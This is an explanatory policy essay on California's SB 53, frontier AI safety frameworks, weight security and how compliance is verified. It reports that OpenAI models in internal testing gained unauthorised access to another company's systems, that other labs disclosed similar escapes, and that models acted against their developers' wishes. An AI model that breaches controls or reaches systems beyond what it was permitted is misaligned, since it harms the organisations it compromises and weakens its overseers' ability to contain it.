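On 21 August 2026, a month after its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in a statement its global affairs team posted on LinkedIn. In the statement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company said it wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also called for stronger cybersecurity "throughout the model-development lifecycle".

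In a large change from 2024, OpenAI was asking a state to require precautions before any harm occurred and while a model was still in training. It still wanted national rules. According to Engadget, the company hinted that state laws could become the basis for a national standard if Congress did not create a framework.

The request has less to do with weight theft than the word "cybersecurity" suggests. OpenAI said it wanted to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls, whereas SB 1047's security clause was mainly about people breaking in. Some defences do both. For example, preventing a model from copying files to an outside computer may also prevent an intruder who has taken control of the model from doing so. But a law drafted only to contain models could leave out background checks, physical security and other protections against spies.

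Constantin reported that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. Anthropic had suggested improvements a year earlier, but that was before the bill passed. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's, but neither joined its request.

The company had a commercial interest in the change. It said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A legal requirement would impose similar costs on its rivals. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes control systems for AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" protecting established companies from newcomers, but added that the protections might still be necessary. The rules would do little to keep newcomers out if, like SB 53's framework duty, they applied only to the largest developers.

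OpenAI has also backed four other California bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. One would create a framework for independent safety assessments, and another would set standards for AI auditors. The assessments could partly replace the audits dropped from SB 53 in 2025, but they would help protect weights only if assessors examined a company's defences as well as its models.

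## What has SB 53 changed in practice?

Leading AI companies were publishing safety policies before SB 53 required them to. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Meta and xAI. The versions it cites for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all predate the law. SB 53 now legally requires large developers to follow the framework they publish. But a company can choose which promises to put in that framework, and at least two companies have kept their older policies separate from it.

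### What the frameworks promise

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. According to Anthropic, the framework covers how the company protects model weights, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The company argued that the law ensures safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", but this is true only of commitments in the compliance framework. For example, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a security standard, set by the voluntary policy, that aims to stop people from illicitly obtaining weights. SB 53 makes that standard binding only as far as the compliance framework repeats it.

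OpenAI made the same split. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under SB 53, exists alongside the older Preparedness Framework. Security takes up two of the new document's 20 numbered pages. OpenAI encrypts weights in storage and in transit, and restricts access to them with controls such as multi-party approval and detailed logging. It also screens employees and contractors, and monitors for unusual activity that might reveal an insider threat.

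In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues found it unclear whether leading developers used access controls or systems for detecting insider threats. OpenAI has now stated that it uses both, but its framework gives little idea of how strong these defences are. The framework does not adopt any of RAND's security levels, and its security section mentions no attackers except insiders. It cites ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type II, an audit of whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Outsiders therefore check some of OpenAI's security, but these are general business standards. A company could meet both standards without being able to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

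Some of OpenAI's wording would also be hard to enforce. Its framework states that granting access to unreleased models "may be monitored and logged", so failing to log it would not clearly break a promise. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, but it does not promise to pause training or deployment if its security falls below a stated level. The framework is so general that OpenAI has little need for SB 53's redaction rules.

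Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is more demanding and comes close to promising a pause. It sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Once a model reaches one of these levels for misuse, such as helping with a biological attack, Google considers further development or deployment acceptable only if the weights have a recommended level of security or one of two exceptions applies.

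The exceptions are broad. Google may still decide that its security is adequate, for example because it matches what other developers provide for similar models. It may also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. SB 1047 also allowed comparisons with other developers, but a court would have judged them instead of the company itself.

Google strengthened its security commitment in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, explains the change. Earlier versions of the framework recommended RAND's level 2 for dangerous misuse capabilities, while the new one recommends "2+", which adds defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These defences include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and security tests that simulate a well-resourced attacker. The reviewer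 welcomed the higher standard but thought the framework still relied on internal judgment with little external accountability.

It is unclear whether SB 53 contributed to this improvement, because Google had already published three versions of its framework before Newsom signed the law. SB 53 may still make the new standard harder to ignore. Google does not appear to have written a separate compliance document, so its main policy would be the binding one. The law also requires Google to publish a justification for material changes. Google announced the revision in a notice added to a Google DeepMind (2025) blog post, under a heading about new, lower capability thresholds rather than the stronger security.

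OpenAI has paused work over security, but it did so under its voluntary policy. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "critical" capability threshold, even if the company does not plan to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have reached that threshold for cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported that the company paused some internal work on Astra until it could put stronger security controls in place. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

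These pauses show that a developer can stop expensive work to improve security, but they are weak evidence of SB 53's effect, because OpenAI's compliance framework did not require them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has designated a different document as its framework under SB 53, so it could probably weaken the Preparedness Framework without having to publish the justification that the law requires.

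### An incident that the law did not reach

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally gained unauthorised access to another company's systems, and the state said the event fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Constantin noted that the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Pho reported that Wiener thought Newsom had made a mistake in choosing the narrower law over SB 1047.

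SB 1047 would probably have required a report. The bill applied from before training, so it would have applied to these unreleased models if they had cost enough to count as covered models. Its list of reportable incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as a major cyberattack on critical infrastructure. OpenAI could have argued that unauthorised access to one technology company did not meet this test. The state could have answered that a model that does this to one company might do it to a hospital or a power grid, which seems the stronger argument.

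Wiener's case is weaker on whether SB 1047 would have prevented the event. The bill required safeguards against critical harm before a developer used a model for anything beyond training and evaluation, and these models were still being tested. Its security clause applied from the start, but it mainly covered people gaining access to a model or misusing it.

The July event also shows how difficult it can be to prove that a company broke its framework. OpenAI says in its framework that it runs models in isolated environments and restricts their outside connections by default. The event does not prove that OpenAI broke this commitment, because the framework describes a precaution without guaranteeing that it will work.

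The public would also depend on a company's candour if an intruder or an employee copied its weights and nobody was hurt. In June 2026, a month before the event at OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) proposed a rule that would close this gap by counting any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights out of the company as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. The proposal is close to the July 2025 draft of SB 53, and it is a change for Anthropic. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found it "surprising" that an earlier Anthropic proposal for transparency legislation contained no security measures.

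### Who checks the promises?

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that because SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, its enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

ARI's criticism is especially strong for weight security. Journalists and researchers can test a public chatbot and sometimes catch a company in a false claim about its safeguards, but they cannot see whether the company encrypts its weights or how many employees can copy them. Insiders can, so the law's whistleblower protections are important, though an engineer may know only one part of a large company's defences.

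Even outside investigators may depend on the company they are investigating. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that METR's inquiry into the July event used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model from the same family as those involved. OpenAI supplied the access free. An investigator might not have been able to do this work with a less cooperative company, though METR's reliance on OpenAI does not show that its findings were wrong.

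Defenders of SB 53 value it partly for what legislators can learn from it. In *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), researchers from the Carnegie Endowment, GovAI and other organisations wrote that governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early but leave society exposed if they wait. They argued that disclosure lets companies try different practices while producing evidence about which ones work. (One of the writers, Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI.) *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, reached a similar view, calling mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

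This defence works better for safety testing than for weight security. If several companies publish how they test for dangerous capabilities, other experts can compare the methods and try to improve them. A list of security controls does not show whether they would stop a capable thief. The most useful evidence would come from thefts and near misses, but SB 53 does not require companies to report most of them. *Trust but Verify* itself called for California to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

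The state's first annual reports under SB 53 may show how large this gap is. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. If the Office's report includes no weight thefts, that will not prove that none occurred.

### California's plans to go further

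Newsom now wants stronger rules than the ones he signed. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated 18 September, directed the Government Operations Agency to study changes to the state's AI safety laws, including placing independent verifiers inside the largest developers' labs, having outsiders verify safety frameworks, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that the order revived parts of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

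Independent verification of frameworks would do the most for weight security, since a verifier could compare a company's written promises with its actual defences. But a verifier who only checks compliance would have to approve a company that promised weak security and delivered it. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) summarises the agency's recommendations, which address this problem. The state, not the companies, would set baseline standards, and developers would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If the standards cover security, California could require a minimum level of protection for weights, which neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 did.

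That is far from certain, because the recent incidents that prompted the order mostly involved AI models acting against their developers' wishes, and its request for a wider definition of critical safety incidents concerns loss of control. The legislature could add such incidents to the definition without requiring developers to report ordinary weight theft. The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown, but this would not stop a stolen copy from running.

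The recommendations are not yet law. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that a California bill usually takes effect the January after it passes, or sooner if it is an urgent bill passed by a two-thirds vote. Developers might therefore not face new requirements until January 2028.

In the meantime, two new laws will help create a profession of AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state approve independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for them. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with an independent verification law for AI, after Connecticut and Virginia. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, as Moses pointed out. SB 813 gives companies a reason to get one voluntarily, because a court may consider the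 audit if someone later sues over harm from their AI. That incentive is weaker for weight theft, because the resulting harm is hard to trace. Newsom's order requires the state to publish its criteria for verifiers by May 2027.

### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and both require developers to address security in their frameworks. The laws differ mainly on audits. According to CSIS, legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before they became law. Both require developers only to disclose whether they use outside evaluators. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

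Illinois went further with SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reported that the law requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Since the same few companies operate in both states, these audits could give Californians some of the verification that SB 53 lacks. Their value for weight security will depend on whether auditors test a company's defences or only read its documents, and on how much of their findings the public can see.

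Congress could override all three states' laws but has not done so. In 2025, it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and then dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national framework and override burdensome state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so until Congress acts, the administration has to persuade a court that a particular law is invalid.

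The federal government has been more willing to intervene when it sees a threat to national security. In June 2026, it created a voluntary scheme for examining powerful models before release and used export controls to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Neither measure gives the public the information about weight security that SB 53 requires. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing its framework requirement, developers could go back to deciding for themselves whether to publish their security practices or follow them.
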